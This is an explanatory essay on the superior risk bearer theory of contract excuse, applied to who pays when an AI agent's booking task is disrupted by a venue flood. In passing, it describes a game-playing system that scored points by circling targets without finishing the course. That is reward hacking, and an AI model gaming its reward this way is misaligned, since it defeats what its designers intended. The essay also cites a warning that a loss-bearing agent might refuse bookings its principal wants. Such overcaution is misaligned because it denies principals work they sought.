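# Who should bear the cost when circumstances change after a task is given to an AI agent: the superior risk bearer theory

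## Excused promises, delegated tasks and the two questions

The superior risk bearer theory belongs to the economic analysis of contract law. Richard Posner and Andrew Rosenfield published it in 1977 to explain when courts free people from their contracts. When a contract makes no provision for an event such as a fire, a war or a jump in prices, the theory assigns the loss to the party who could have prevented it or insured against it at lower cost.

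Similar events now disrupt tasks that people give to AI agents, software that works in several steps and acts on outside systems such as booking sites. Someone gives an agent an instruction in the evening, a fact the instruction depended on changes overnight, and by morning there is a cost that nobody planned for. Contract lawyers have argued about such costs for centuries.

### How a promisor gets out of a promise

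By default, a promisor (the party who must perform a promise) has to perform it or pay damages to the promisee (the party owed performance). The usual measure is expectation damages, which is enough money to put the promisee where performance would have put them. In *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), a decision of the English Court of Queen's Bench, Justice Blackburn stated that someone who has promised a thing without qualification owes damages for not doing it, even if unforeseen accidents have made it unexpectedly burdensome or impossible.

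He then declined to apply the rule to the case before him. Lawyers use "excuse" for the rules that free a party from a promise because of a later event. The effect is called "discharge", which means that the duty ends and the promisor owes no damages for not performing. Three doctrines of excuse matter here.

The oldest of these excuses is impossibility, which releases a promisor who can no longer perform. Its leading case is *Taylor v Caldwell*. The owners of the Surrey Gardens and Music Hall had agreed to let it for four days in the summer of 1861, at £100 a day, for concerts. Before the first concert, a fire destroyed the hall through no fault of either side. The promoters sued to recover what they had spent on advertisements and preparations. The judge, Blackburn, observed that the parties had evidently never thought about a fire. But both had contracted on the basis that the hall would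 exist, and he reasoned that people making such a contract would have agreed, if asked, that its destruction should end the deal. He therefore read that condition into the agreement and excused both sides.

Excusing a promise also allocates the loss, because it leaves each party with whatever the event has already cost them. Here the owners went without their rent, and the promoters could not recover what they had spent.

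Frustration of purpose applies when both sides could still perform but an event has removed the reason for the contract. In *Krell v Henry* (1903), Henry had agreed to pay £75 to use a flat on Pall Mall over two days in June 1902 to watch the coronation processions. The King fell ill and the processions did not take place on those days. The flat was still available and Henry could still pay, but the English Court of Appeal held that he did not owe the outstanding £50, because both parties had understood the processions to be the foundation of the contract, even though the written terms never mentioned them.

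Lord Justice Vaughan Williams illustrated the limit of this reasoning with a man who hires a cab to take him to Epsom on Derby Day at the inflated price of £10. If the race is called off, he still owes the fare, because any other cab would have done as well and his wish to see the race was his own affair. The flat, however, was on offer because of the view from its windows.

That distinction mattered in *7200 Scottsdale Road General Partners v. Kuhn Farm Machinery, Inc.* (1995), an Arizona Court of Appeals case about 190 guest rooms that Kuhn, a seller of farm machinery, had reserved at a resort for a dealers' convention in March 1991. The Gulf War began that January, dealers grew nervous about flying, and Kuhn cancelled the convention. The court held that Kuhn could not plead impossibility or anything close to it, because Kuhn only had to pay and nothing stopped it from paying. Kuhn's claim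 of frustration of purpose also failed. Kuhn said it had wanted the convention to showcase its European staff, but it could not show that the resort had understood this to be the point of the contract. The fear of domestic flights may have made the event uneconomical, but the court did not consider that substantial frustration.

Impracticability, the third doctrine, excuses a promisor who could perform, but only with extreme and unreasonable difficulty or expense. Camero (2015), in *Mission Impracticable*, traces it to a 1916 California case, *Mineral Park Land Co. v. Howard*, in which the court treated an act as impossible if a party could do it only at "an excessive and unreasonable cost". Two texts now set out the doctrine in the United States. Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that each state enacts separately, applies to sellers of goods. Section 261 of the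 *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the general law, covers contracts of every kind. Both apply when an event whose "non-occurrence" was "a basic assumption" of the contract has made performance impracticable. The Restatement also requires that the promisor was not at fault.

The statute imposes duties on a seller who claims the excuse. Under Nebraska's version, *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 2-615* (1963), a seller who can still deliver some of the goods must divide them fairly among customers, and must in any case tell the buyer in good time that delivery will be late or won't happen. Under *Lambert v. City of Columbus*, a 1993 Nebraska decision, that notice is one of four things a seller has to establish, so a seller with a good reason for not delivering can still lose the excuse by failing to give notice.

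Courts rarely grant this excuse, as Camero reports, and they generally look for some version of four elements. The event must have made performance impracticable, the parties must have assumed that it would not happen, the party seeking excuse must not have caused it, and the contract must not have already put the risk on that party. The last element is the difficult one because a contract that never mentions floods gives little indication of who was to bear the risk of a flood. Posner and Rosenfield's theory is one proposal for deciding who bears the risk in such cases.

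### Why contracts and instructions have gaps

The casebook chapter *Reality and Illusion*, published on Open Casebook, explains that every contract rests on an endless series of assumptions about how the world is and will be, and that the parties consciously consider only a minute fraction of them. Nobody hiring a concert hall, for example, lists the reasons it might cease to exist. This is a better explanation than careless drafting for why contracts don't mention some events.

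A contract with no gaps, which economists call a complete contingent contract, would specify what the person doing the work receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, collect the reasons why real contracts fall short of this. People cannot imagine every contingency, and thinking through and drafting the ones they can imagine takes time and money. Some facts are no use in a contract because a court could never verify them. Parties also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate once they know more or to let a judge complete the terms with better information. A party who knows something about a risk may also avoid raising it, because doing so would reveal what they know.

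Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither party means it to require delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten, even though the contract looks complete. Releasing the seller after the hurricane is a case of excuse, though Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not call it that.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a parallel between contracts and AI. Developers train many AI systems with a reward function, a rule that scores the system's actions. Like a contract, a reward function reflects the circumstances its designer thought about. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to race, but the system scored highly by circling around the targets without finishing the course. Most of the reasons contracts have gaps also apply to reward functions.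 Designers cannot foresee everything, specifying more takes engineering effort, and known techniques cannot teach some goals, much as courts cannot verify some facts. The strategic reasons apply less well, since designers do not bargain with a machine over its reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

An instruction to a finished product differs from a reward function, which the developer sets during training. The customer types the instruction afterwards, usually in a sentence or two. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) applies the incomplete-contract account to large language models, the text-generating systems on which many current AI agents run. It allows the user as well as the developer to be the principal, whose goals the system is supposed to serve. On its account,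 a user who types a prompt implicitly proposes a contract. But the reward in its model still comes from training, so the prompt does not set it.

The claim that a customer's instruction is incomplete for the same reasons as a contract is therefore an inference from this work, and neither paper argues it in those terms. The inference seems safe. A person who asks for hotel rooms does not list the circumstances in which they would rather not have them, and would probably think that doing so was not worth the time.

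Language models are good at predicting missing contract terms, which makes it less clear how hard such gaps are to fill. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts, typically one saying what happens if a stated event occurs, and asked lay readers, practising lawyers and language models to predict it from the rest of the document. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate of chance, while lawyers were right 59% of the time and the models 88%. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal and right about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual.

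This finding may not carry over fully to instructions, for two reasons. First, the parties had actually written every hidden term, so there was a correct answer to find. Arbel and Hoffman think models could probably also recover many terms the parties never wrote, but that is an extrapolation. Second, the models had a whole contract to read, and their accuracy fell when the experimenters withheld it. A one-line instruction gives a model much less context. However, Arbel and Hoffman attribute about two thirds of the models' success to general expectations about how deals work, which a model can also apply to a short instruction. It might guess quite well what most customers would want, but do worse with an unusual customer.

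Being good at guessing the terms that others leave out does not seem to make a model careful to include its own, so having an agent draft a contract does not guarantee fewer gaps. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents negotiated contracts with one another in ordinary language, which let them include any contingencies they liked. They mostly failed to use this freedom, and the contracts they reached were worth less than those of a simple rule-based negotiator.

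### Who pays, and what the agent may do

When an event falls into a gap, there are two things to decide, and it is easy to run them together.

One question is who pays for the change. This was the only question left in *Taylor v Caldwell*. The hall had burned down, nobody could save the concerts, and the judges had to decide which side would bear the loss.

The other question is whether the agent may depart from its instruction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate it with an example from earlier AI safety research. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, with a reward for each box moved. Later, a vase of water stands in its path. The reward doesn't account for vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human mover on the same terms walks around it, because she takes her contract to include an implied term against breaking things, which courts and ordinary social disapproval would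 back up. She also understands that the implied terms have limits, and that nobody will expect her to finish the job if her employer locks her out. The right action can also change with the facts. If the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and there is no time to go around, perhaps the vase should be knocked over.

A deviation is any departure from the instruction as given, including waiting, stopping or doing something else. In an ordinary contract, the law can often let the promisor decide whether to deviate, because the promisor also bears the cost. Kuhn wrote to the resort on 14 February 1991 asking to reschedule, and four days later, before any reply, told its dealers that the convention was off. That was Kuhn's decision, and the Arizona court refused to let Kuhn pass the consequences to the resort.

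An AI agent decides whether to carry on with a task, but the money at stake belongs to the principal who gave it the task, or perhaps to the provider (the company that builds or supplies the agent) or a third party. Whether the agent should carry on and who should bear the cost are therefore separate questions. A principal may be glad that the agent stopped and still be the right party to pay for the stopping. A provider may owe a refund under its own terms even if the agent did exactly as it was told. Posner and Rosenfield devised their test for deciding who bears a loss, so it is not necessarily a good test for deciding what an agent should do.

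### Forty hotel rooms

Suppose a conference organiser (the principal) tells an AI agent to book 40 hotel rooms tonight at $300 each. The rate is non-refundable, so the booking commits the organiser to paying $12,000. The organiser does not mention the conference venue or say what should happen if something goes wrong there.

At 2 a.m., with the rooms still unbooked, the agent reads that the venue has flooded. The flood is a changed circumstance, which here means an event that happens after the instruction and removes a fact the instruction depended on. The hotel is unaffected, and it will have a contract with the organiser only if the agent books.

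At 6 a.m. the price rises to $420 a room. The same 40 rooms now cost $16,800, which is $4,800 more than overnight. Nobody has yet said whether the conference will move to another building, be postponed or be cancelled.

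## How Posner and Rosenfield pick the party who bears the loss

When a concert hall burns down and the contract doesn't mention fire, a judge needs a rule for deciding who pays. Posner and Rosenfield (1977), in *Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law*, found one by treating contracts as a form of insurance. One party can often carry the risk of fire for less than the other, and that party is the superior risk bearer. If the promisor is the superior risk bearer, the court should award damages rather than excuse the promisor. If the promisee is, the court should discharge the contract and leave the promisee with the loss.

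The same approach covers all three doctrines of excuse. Wagner's *In Defense of the Impossibility Defense* (1995) calls Posner and Rosenfield's article seminal and quotes their view that there is "no functional distinction" between the doctrines. Either party to a deal can be the promisor who wants to be excused. In *Taylor v Caldwell* it was the owners, who had promised a hall, and in *Krell v Henry* it was Henry, who had promised money.

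A court using the test first checks whether the contract already assigns the risk. If it doesn't, the court asks which party could have prevented the event at reasonable cost. If neither could, it asks which party could have insured against the event more cheaply.

### Whether the contract already places the risk

The superior risk bearer test is a default rule, so it applies only where the parties have not agreed otherwise. If a small firm promises to deliver "whatever happens", the court should hold it to that promise even if the firm is badly placed to carry the risk, because it presumably charged for making the promise. According to Wagner, it is a settled axiom of the economic analysis of law that courts should enforce fully negotiated bargains. If a contract allocated every risk efficiently, there would be no need for a doctrine of excuse.

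It is harder to tell whether a contract has assigned a risk without saying so. In *Krell v Henry*, the flat owner's lawyers argued that Henry had taken on the risk of a cancelled procession along with the right to use the rooms. Lord Justice Romer, in a judgment reprinted by Open Casebook, agreed to excuse Henry only "with some doubt", because he thought Henry might have accepted that risk. If a majority of the three judges had found that he had, Henry would have lost, whichever side could insure more cheaply.

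As a shortcut, courts often infer that a promisor accepted a risk if he could have foreseen the event and did not ask for a clause about it. The idea goes back at least to *Paradine v Jane* (1647), in which the court held a promisor to his word "because he might have provided against it by his contract".

The American statute on sales gives this inference little support. Prance (1986), in *Commercial Impracticability*, points out that section 2-615 never uses the word "unforeseeable", and that "unforeseen" appears only in the official comments. Camero also thinks it is a bad inference. The parties may not have foreseen what a judge later finds foreseeable, especially since events look more predictable once they have happened. Or they may have foreseen the risk but run out of time or money, or failed to agree on who should bear it.

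The superior risk bearer test still uses foreseeability, but as evidence for a later step. A party who could foresee an event was probably better able to prevent it or insure against it. That is a reason to assign that party the risk, even if nothing suggests that they agreed to take it.

### Who could have prevented it

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a fire at a supplier's workshop will cause a loss of $50,000. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, or $500. An electrical inspection that removes the risk is worth having if it costs $200, but not if it costs $800. In the test, a precaution has a "reasonable cost" if it costs less than the expected loss it removes.

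If the supplier could have bought the $200 inspection, the court should not excuse them from paying damages after a fire. A supplier who expects to pay damages will buy the inspection, because $200 is less than $500. They would have less reason to buy it if they expected to be excused, and the customer can't reduce the risk without access to the wiring.

This part of the test has a precursor in tort law, which covers accidents and other civil wrongs. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi developed the idea of the cheapest cost avoider, the party who could have avoided an accident at the lowest cost. Making that party pay gives them a reason to take precautions. Calabresi also wanted accident law to spread losses so that they would not ruin the people who suffered them, which is similar to the insurance part of Posner and Rosenfield's test.

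The main difference between the two settings is that a supplier and a customer deal with each other before any loss occurs, so whoever takes on a risk can ask for a price that reflects it, whereas a driver and a pedestrian usually meet for the first time in the accident.

### Who could have insured against it

Often nobody could have prevented the event at a reasonable cost, but the promisor may still have to bear the loss. Posner and Rosenfield compare the promisor to an insurance company, which cannot stop a customer's house from burning down but must still pay the claim. A promisor may likewise have sold insurance, in effect, as part of the contract.

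People buy insurance because they are risk-averse. Harvard's *Risk*, a teaching page on law and economics, gives the example of Mary, who owes Joe $100. She offers to pay it now or to flip a coin and pay him either $200 or nothing. The two offers are worth the same on average. If Joe doesn't care which he gets, he is risk-neutral, and if he prefers the certain $100, he is risk-averse. For a risk-averse person, a 1% chance of losing $50,000 is worse than a certain bill for $500, so they will pay more than $500 to avoid the risk. How much more they will pay varies from one party to another, so both can gain by trading the risk.

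Posner and Rosenfield look at two costs to decide which party is the cheaper insurer. The first is the cost of appraising the risk. An insurer needs to know both how likely the event is and how large the loss would be to work out what to charge. The second is the cost of pooling the risk with other risks so that the total loss becomes more predictable.

Pooling makes total losses more predictable as the number of contracts grows. A firm with 100 contracts, each with an independent 1% chance of the $50,000 loss, expects one loss a year. But it has about a 37% chance of no losses and a 26% chance of two or more, so its annual bill is hard to predict. A firm with 10,000 such contracts expects 100 losses, and the number will fall between 80 and 120 in about 19 years out of 20. It can treat the losses as a running cost and add about $500 to each price. Pooling doesn't work this way if one event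 can cause all the losses at once.

A party can pool a risk within its own business, which economists call self-insurance, or pay an insurance company to pool it. Insurance companies charge for their administrative costs as well as the expected loss, so self-insurance is often cheaper for a party with many similar contracts. A company's owners can also self-insure by holding shares in many other companies, so that one bad contract hardly affects their wealth.

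Discharge is easy to justify when the promisor could not reasonably have prevented the event, the promisee knew more about its probability and the likely loss, and the promisee could have pooled the risk while the promisor would have had to buy insurance. Wagner reports that Posner and Rosenfield would also discharge the contract of an employee who dies, if the employer claimed damages for the unfinished work. That seems right on most of these factors. The employer knows what losing a particular worker would cost and, if it has a large staff, can pool the risk of a death among them. But the employee may know more about their own health, so not every factor favours discharge even here.

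### Why both parties would choose this rule

Courts have long filled gaps in contracts by asking what the parties would have agreed, as Blackburn did when he excused the owners of the Surrey music hall. Halpern (1987), in *Application of the Doctrine of Commercial Impracticability*, calls this presumed intent a fiction, in which courts assume the parties intended what they reasonably would have written if required to deal with the matter. A court still has to decide what reasonable parties would have written. Posner and Rosenfield answer that they would have given the risk to whoever could bear it more cheaply and adjusted the price to match.

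To see why, suppose neither party can prevent the workshop fire. The supplier is a small firm that one such loss might bankrupt, so carrying the risk is as bad for it as losing $1,500 for sure. The customer is a large firm with thousands of similar contracts, so it can carry the same risk for $600, which is the $500 expected loss plus $100 in administrative costs.

If the supplier bears the risk, it has to build $1,500 into its price. If the parties instead move the risk to the customer and cut the price by $1,000, the supplier loses $1,000 in revenue but avoids a $1,500 cost, so it is $500 better off. The customer takes on a $600 cost but saves $1,000, so it is $400 better off. Together they gain $900, the difference between their costs of bearing the risk. Any price cut between $600 and $1,500 would leave both better off.

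If two firms would gain $900 from the clause but spend $1,000 on lawyers to agree on it, they are right to leave it out. A court that reliably supplies the same term gives them the $900 without the legal bill. It saves them even more on all the other risks they would have had to discuss, nearly all of which will never happen.

This argument depends on the parties knowing the rule when they set the price. If the customer learns only after the fire that it bears the loss, it got no price cut in return, and the ruling just moves money from one party to the other. Later parties benefit if they read the ruling and price their own contracts accordingly, which they can do only if they can predict which of them a court will pick. Critics such as Alan Sykes doubt that the gains from the doctrine are worth the uncertainty and litigation it creates.

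There are also doubts about what the parties would have agreed. Wagner accepts that rational, self-interested parties may fail to reach an efficient bargain even when it would benefit both of them. Andrew Kull, whom Wagner quotes, argues that courts cannot usefully allocate "unidentified risks" by default rules. His argument seems strongest for events so strange that neither party could have priced them, and weaker for fires, which insurers price every day. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes a study by Uri Benoliel of what firms write in their contracts, and its findings count against Posner and Rosenfield's prediction.

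The parties might also agree to split the loss. In *Aluminum Company of America v. Essex Group* (1980), Alcoa had contracted to process aluminium for Essex for fifteen years at a price tied partly to a general index of wholesale prices. After the oil crisis, Alcoa's energy costs rose much faster than the index, and it projected losses of more than $75 million. The judge rewrote the price so that the two companies shared the loss, rather than excusing Alcoa or holding it to the original price. Halpern reports that the decision had little influence on other judges over the next seven years.

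Risk aversion gives some support to the judge's decision. The extra cost of bearing a risk, beyond the expected loss, rises roughly with the square of the amount at stake. If carrying a whole loss would cost either of two similar firms an extra $1,000, carrying half would cost each about $250, so sharing would halve the total extra cost. But sharing requires both firms to appraise the risk and a court to choose the shares. The case for giving the whole loss to one party is strongest when that party can pool the risk so well that the extra cost almost disappears.

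### The printing machine

In Posner and Rosenfield's example, a manufacturer agrees to build a custom-designed printing machine for a commercial printer. The manufacturer finishes the machine, but before delivery a fire destroys the printer's premises and puts the printer out of business. Nobody else wants the machine, and the manufacturer sues for the price. The printer asks the court to excuse it from paying. The printer is the promisor here because the dispute is about its promise to pay.

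The contract does not mention fire. The fire was not the printer's fault, and the printer could not have prevented it at any reasonable cost. The manufacturer had no control over the building. That leaves insurance, where the factors conflict:

| Factor | Printer | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a fire | Knows the building, its wiring and what it stores there | Would have to send someone to look |
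| Size of the loss | Knows the contract price | Knows what it has spent at each stage and what it could resell |
| Pooling | May be able to extend an existing fire policy | Can spread the risk over its customers if it has enough of them |

The manufacturer is clearly better at estimating the size of the loss, but this advantage may not matter much. The contract price gives the printer a rough upper limit, and the manufacturer could tell the printer in a sentence that the finished machine would have no other buyer. It would be harder for the printer to describe the condition of its building to the manufacturer.

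For example, suppose the machine's price is $200,000 and the chance of a fire before delivery is 0.5%, so the expected loss is $1,000. The printer's insurer would add this risk to the existing policy for $1,300. The manufacturer would have to spend $700 on inspecting the building and would count the risk as a $1,200 cost, for a total of $1,900. The printer is the cheaper insurer by $600, so the court should refuse the excuse, and the printer or its insurer should pay for the machine.

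Now suppose the manufacturer sells to hundreds of printers. It doesn't need to inspect any of them, because it can use the average rate of fires in the trade and add $1,100 to every price. The manufacturer can now bear the risk for $200 less than the printer can, so the court should excuse the printer. The contract and the fire are the same in both versions, so the right result depends on facts about the two businesses that a judge would have to estimate years later.

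### The wheat ship and the Suez Canal

Judges were already comparing the parties' ability to insure before the 1977 article. The best-known example is Judge J. Skelly Wright's opinion for a federal appeals court in Washington in *Transatlantic Financing Corp. v. United States* (1966). Egypt had nationalised the Suez Canal Company in July 1956. On 2 October, during the crisis that followed, the shipping company Transatlantic agreed to carry a full cargo of wheat for the US government from the Gulf coast of the United States to Iran. The contract named no route, although the usual one ran through the canal.

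The ship sailed on 27 October. Egypt closed the canal on 2 November, after Israel, Britain and France had invaded, and it stayed closed until the following April. The ship went around the Cape of Good Hope, which added about 3,000 miles to a 10,000-mile voyage. Transatlantic delivered the wheat and then claimed $43,972 in extra costs, about 14% of the contract's value of roughly $306,000.

Wright would excuse a party only if something unexpected had happened, neither agreement nor custom had allocated the risk, and the event had made performance commercially impracticable. *Contracts, Cold War, and Foreign Policy* (2026), an annotation of the case, notes that Transatlantic met the first requirement because the canal closed unexpectedly mid-voyage. Wright would not treat the foreseeability of a closure as proof that Transatlantic had accepted the risk. But he thought that signing during the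 crisis indicated some willingness to take abnormal risks, so he judged the claim of impracticability more strictly.

Wright discussed insurance under impracticability. He reasoned that Transatlantic could buy it at least as easily as the government and that, if anything, it was more reasonable to expect shipowners to insure against war. In his view, shipowners can best calculate what another route would cost, and so how much insurance they need, and they follow international troubles closely because these affect their trade. These two reasons correspond to Posner and Rosenfield's two appraisal factors, the size of the loss and its probability, and both made the shipowner the better insurer.

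It is less clear which party could pool the risk better. Posner and Rosenfield observe that a shipowner with several vessels on different routes can spread the cost of a closure among them. But the other party was the United States government, which could surely absorb $43,972 more easily than any shipping company. If pooling had been the only consideration, Transatlantic should have won. The result fits the test only if knowing the risk counts for more than size, or if the loss was too small for size to matter.

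Insurance was also only one of Wright's reasons. He noted that the ship and crew were fit for the longer voyage, that the voyage would not harm the cargo, and that the cost had not risen enough to justify relief. The case is therefore good evidence that a court found the comparison useful, but it doesn't show that the comparison alone would have decided it.

Some courts have relied on the size of the loss instead. Wagner describes *Florida Power & Light v. Westinghouse* (1987), in which Westinghouse had sold a nuclear reactor to a utility and agreed to dispose of the used fuel. Both expected the fuel to be reprocessed, earning Westinghouse $20 million. A change in federal policy ruled out reprocessing and left Westinghouse with $80 million in storage costs. The court excused Westinghouse because the loss was four or five times the profit it had expected. A court applying the superior risk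 bearer test would have asked whether Westinghouse or the utility was better placed to anticipate the change in nuclear policy and provide for it, and might well have ruled against Westinghouse.

In *Transatlantic*, the parties dealt with what the ship should do separately from who should pay. When the canal closed, the company's representative asked a government official for instructions and more money. The official replied that he expected the company to complete the voyage and did not think it was owed anything extra, but that it was free to file a claim. The wheat reached Iran at the end of December 1956, and the court decided who should pay almost ten years later.

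Wright also objected to the form of the claim. A successful excuse ends the contract, so Transatlantic should have asked for the value of the whole voyage. Instead, it kept the agreed price and asked for the extra cost on top.

### Reducing the loss afterwards

Prevention and insurance both concern what the parties could have done before the event. One party may also be able to reduce the loss after the event, which lawyers call mitigation. Wagner describes Bruce's *An Economic Analysis of the Impossibility Doctrine* (1982) as a slight modification of Posner and Rosenfield's approach that puts more emphasis on mitigation.

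Mitigation can change who should bear the loss in the printing machine example. Suppose the fire happens when the manufacturer has spent $90,000 and still has $110,000 to spend. The manufacturer can stop work, reuse the parts or adapt the design for another customer, and the printer can do none of these things. The manufacturer has little reason to stop if it is sure of receiving the full price, but it will stop at once if it bears the loss. Contract law already deals with part of this problem by refusing damages for losses that the claimant could reasonably have avoided, but a court then has to work out what the manufacturer could have saved, which is unnecessary if the manufacturer bears the loss.

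The same reasoning may help justify *Krell v Henry*. The King recovered and was crowned that August. An owner whose windows overlooked the new route could sell the view again, while Henry had no use for two days in a flat with no procession to watch.

There is also a case for giving less weight to which party was better informed. A fire insurer knows less about a house than its occupant does, but it still carries the risk. It asks questions, charges more for thatched roofs and refuses to pay if the answers were false. If information is easy to pass on, the party who has it can disclose it, and the party who is better at pooling risks can take this one. Knowledge should count for more when it is hard to pass on. It should also count for more when the other party can't check it, because a printer who wants the manufacturer to carry the risk of fire has a reason to describe the wiring as sound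 even if it isn't.

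## Who can bear a loss when the agent is software

Posner and Rosenfield's test compares two parties who could both pay, like the printer and the manufacturer of the printing machine. In a delegated task, the natural pair is the principal who gave the instruction and the agent who carried it out. That comparison works if the agent is a person or a travel agency, but not if it is software, which cannot pay.

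In most countries, only a legal person can owe damages. Legal persons include human beings, companies and any other bodies that the law recognises, but not AI agents, as Solicitors Journal, a magazine for British lawyers, explains. A court cannot hold an AI agent liable, so it has to attribute what the agent does to a person or company behind it. Nor can an agent own property or make contracts in its own right. It therefore has no money to pay a judgment and cannot buy insurance.

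"The agent should bear the loss" has to mean that somebody else should, such as the company that built the agent, the business that supplied it, or an insurer. These may be three different companies, and the phrase does not specify which one.

### Giving the agent its own money

A legislature could make AI agents legal persons, a proposal mentioned in *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025). That alone would not let an agent bear a loss. A company is also a legal person, and it cannot pay its debts if its bank account is empty. Someone would have to put money in the agent's account. If the provider deposits $5,000, the provider bears the first $5,000 of any loss, and nobody covers the rest. If the organiser deposits it, the organiser pays for its own losses from a different account.

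Liability is also supposed to encourage precautions. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) points out that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how fines or prison could deter them. Developers could try to build agents that care about their own funds, but he warns that this could give an agent a conflict of interest with the person it works for. For example, an agent that had to pay for unused rooms might avoid booking any, even when the organiser would gladly accept the risk.

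Courts fine companies even though a company, like software, cannot feel a fine. The threat of a fine works because managers and shareholders respond to it. The same reasoning supports making an AI agent's provider pay for some losses, because the provider employs people who can change the software.

### The possible payers in the hotel example

The flood at the conference venue can cause two losses, depending on what the agent does. If the agent books the 40 rooms at $300 and the organiser then cancels the conference, the organiser has spent $12,000 on rooms that nobody will use. If the agent waits and the conference moves to another building, the organiser still needs the rooms and has to pay $4,800 more for them at 6 a.m. In both cases the organiser pays the hotel, and so bears the loss unless a contract or a court shifts it to someone else.

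| Party | How the loss could reach it |
|---|---|
| Organiser | Pays the hotel and cannot pass the cost on |
| Business that supplies the agent, such as a travel site | Has promised refunds, or has broken its contract with the organiser |
| Company that built the agent, if different | Owes the supplying business money under their contract, or is liable for a defective product |
| Hotel | Refunds the organiser, or loses a dispute over the payment |
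| Card company | Reverses the payment and cannot recover the money from the hotel |
| Venue | Owes the organiser compensation under the hire agreement |
| Insurer | Has sold a policy to one of the others that covers the loss |

The hotel might lose the least. By 6 a.m. it is charging $420 for rooms that the organiser booked at $300, so it might even profit from releasing the organiser and reselling the rooms. But the organiser would struggle to make the hotel release it. Kuhn, the machinery seller whose convention the Gulf War disrupted, had to pay for its rooms even though the resort knew they were for a convention. If the agent books 40 rooms without mentioning a conference, the organiser's case is weaker than Kuhn's.

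Third parties can also lose money without agreeing to deal with an AI agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a bot that reserves restaurant tables and resells the reservations. If nobody turns up, the restaurant has an empty table. Unless a card or other guarantee secures the booking, the restaurant can only pursue the bot's developer, if it can work out who that is. A hotel that lets agents book with free cancellation runs a similar risk. A non-refundable rate protects the hotel because it is paid in advance.

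The superior risk bearer test compares the two sides of a contract, so with this many possible payers it applies separately to the organiser and the hotel, the organiser and the supplying business, and that business and the builder. The supplying business and the builder probably need the least help from a court. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who study how jurors assign fault when AI causes harm, observe that the business that deploys an AI system and the company that develops it are both likely to be corporations. They can negotiate in advance over who pays if it malfunctions. The test is more likely to matter between the organiser and the supplying business, where one side wrote the contract and the other clicked to accept it.

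Kolt suggests another way to choose among the people who design, operate and use AI agents. He would consider each one's ability to prevent harm and resources to remedy it. Evidence of the ability to prevent harm includes who has seen the results of safety tests and who can change how the agent works. These two criteria are close to the prevention and insurance parts of Posner and Rosenfield's test. However, Kolt is discussing harm from unsafe agents, so applying his argument to a hotel bill that rose because of a flood extends it.

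A party can also have ample resources without being the cheaper insurer. In the wheat ship case, the court thought the shipping company could insure at least as easily as the far richer United States government. A provider worth billions could easily pay $4,800, but it might know nothing about the venue, the organiser's plans or local hotel prices. Its wealth is a reason to make it pay under Kolt's second criterion, but the cost of appraising the risk is a reason not to under Posner and Rosenfield's test.

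Tort law sometimes imposes joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the whole award from any defendant who is partly at fault. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 loss for which the victim is 1% at fault, one defendant is 1% at fault and another is 98% at fault. If the second defendant can't pay, the victim can collect $99,000 from the first. This rule protects victims from defendants who can't pay, but the defendant who pays must still have done something wrong. It would not make a provider pay if its agent behaved sensibly throughout the flood.

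### What a human agent pays for

For centuries, agency law has dealt with people who act on behalf of others. The standard summary in the United States is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), from the same institute as the restatement of contract law. An agency relationship exists when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents.

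Section 8.09 of the Restatement requires agents to follow lawful instructions and stay within their authority, which includes more than the principal has spelled out. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose boss hands over an urgent document at 3 p.m. and says it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. Three courier services are available, for $75, $100 and $150, and the assistant picks the most expensive. The boss set no limit and stressed the urgency, so the assistant probably had implied authority to spend the $150.

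Who pays for the courier depends on whether the assistant had that authority. Under section 8.14, a principal must indemnify an agent for the costs of authorised acts. If the assistant paid the $150 personally, the boss must pay it back. The boss must also cover the assistant's legal costs if the delivery leads to a lawsuit.

An agent who goes beyond their authority has no such protection. Riedl and Desai change the example so that the boss sets a limit of $100 and the assistant spends $150. If the overspending was unauthorised, the assistant owes the extra $50. Such an agent may also lose pay, and a disloyal one may owe punitive damages.

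Agency law protects the third party too. When an agent discloses who the principal is and acts with authority, the contract binds the principal and the third party, but not the agent. Desai and Riedl argue that nobody would deal with an agent if principals could accept the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the others. If the agent does not reveal the principal, the third party can hold the agent to the contract.

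A principal may have to honour even an unauthorised contract if they gave the third party reason to believe that the agent had authority, for example by giving the agent an impressive job title and a business card. If the principal is not bound, the third party can generally claim its losses from the agent, because anyone who acts as an agent implicitly guarantees that they have authority.

Suppose the organiser had hired a human booking agent for the conference. If the agent had booked the rooms at 11 p.m., before the flood, the booking would have been authorised. The organiser would owe the hotel $12,000 whatever happened to the venue, and would have to reimburse the agent if the agent had paid.

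If the agent read about the flood at 2 a.m. and booked ten minutes later, who bears the loss would depend on whether the agent still had authority. Under section 3.09, authority ends when circumstances change so that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the action. The flood may have been such a change, in which case the booking was unauthorised and the agent might have to cover the $12,000. But the organiser might well move the conference to another building and still need the rooms, and then the agent could reasonably have gone ahead at the organiser's expense.

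If the agent waited until morning, the organiser would pay the extra $4,800 only if a reasonable agent could read the instruction to book "tonight" as allowing a delay for news about the venue. Otherwise the agent would have disobeyed the instruction and would be responsible for the cost.

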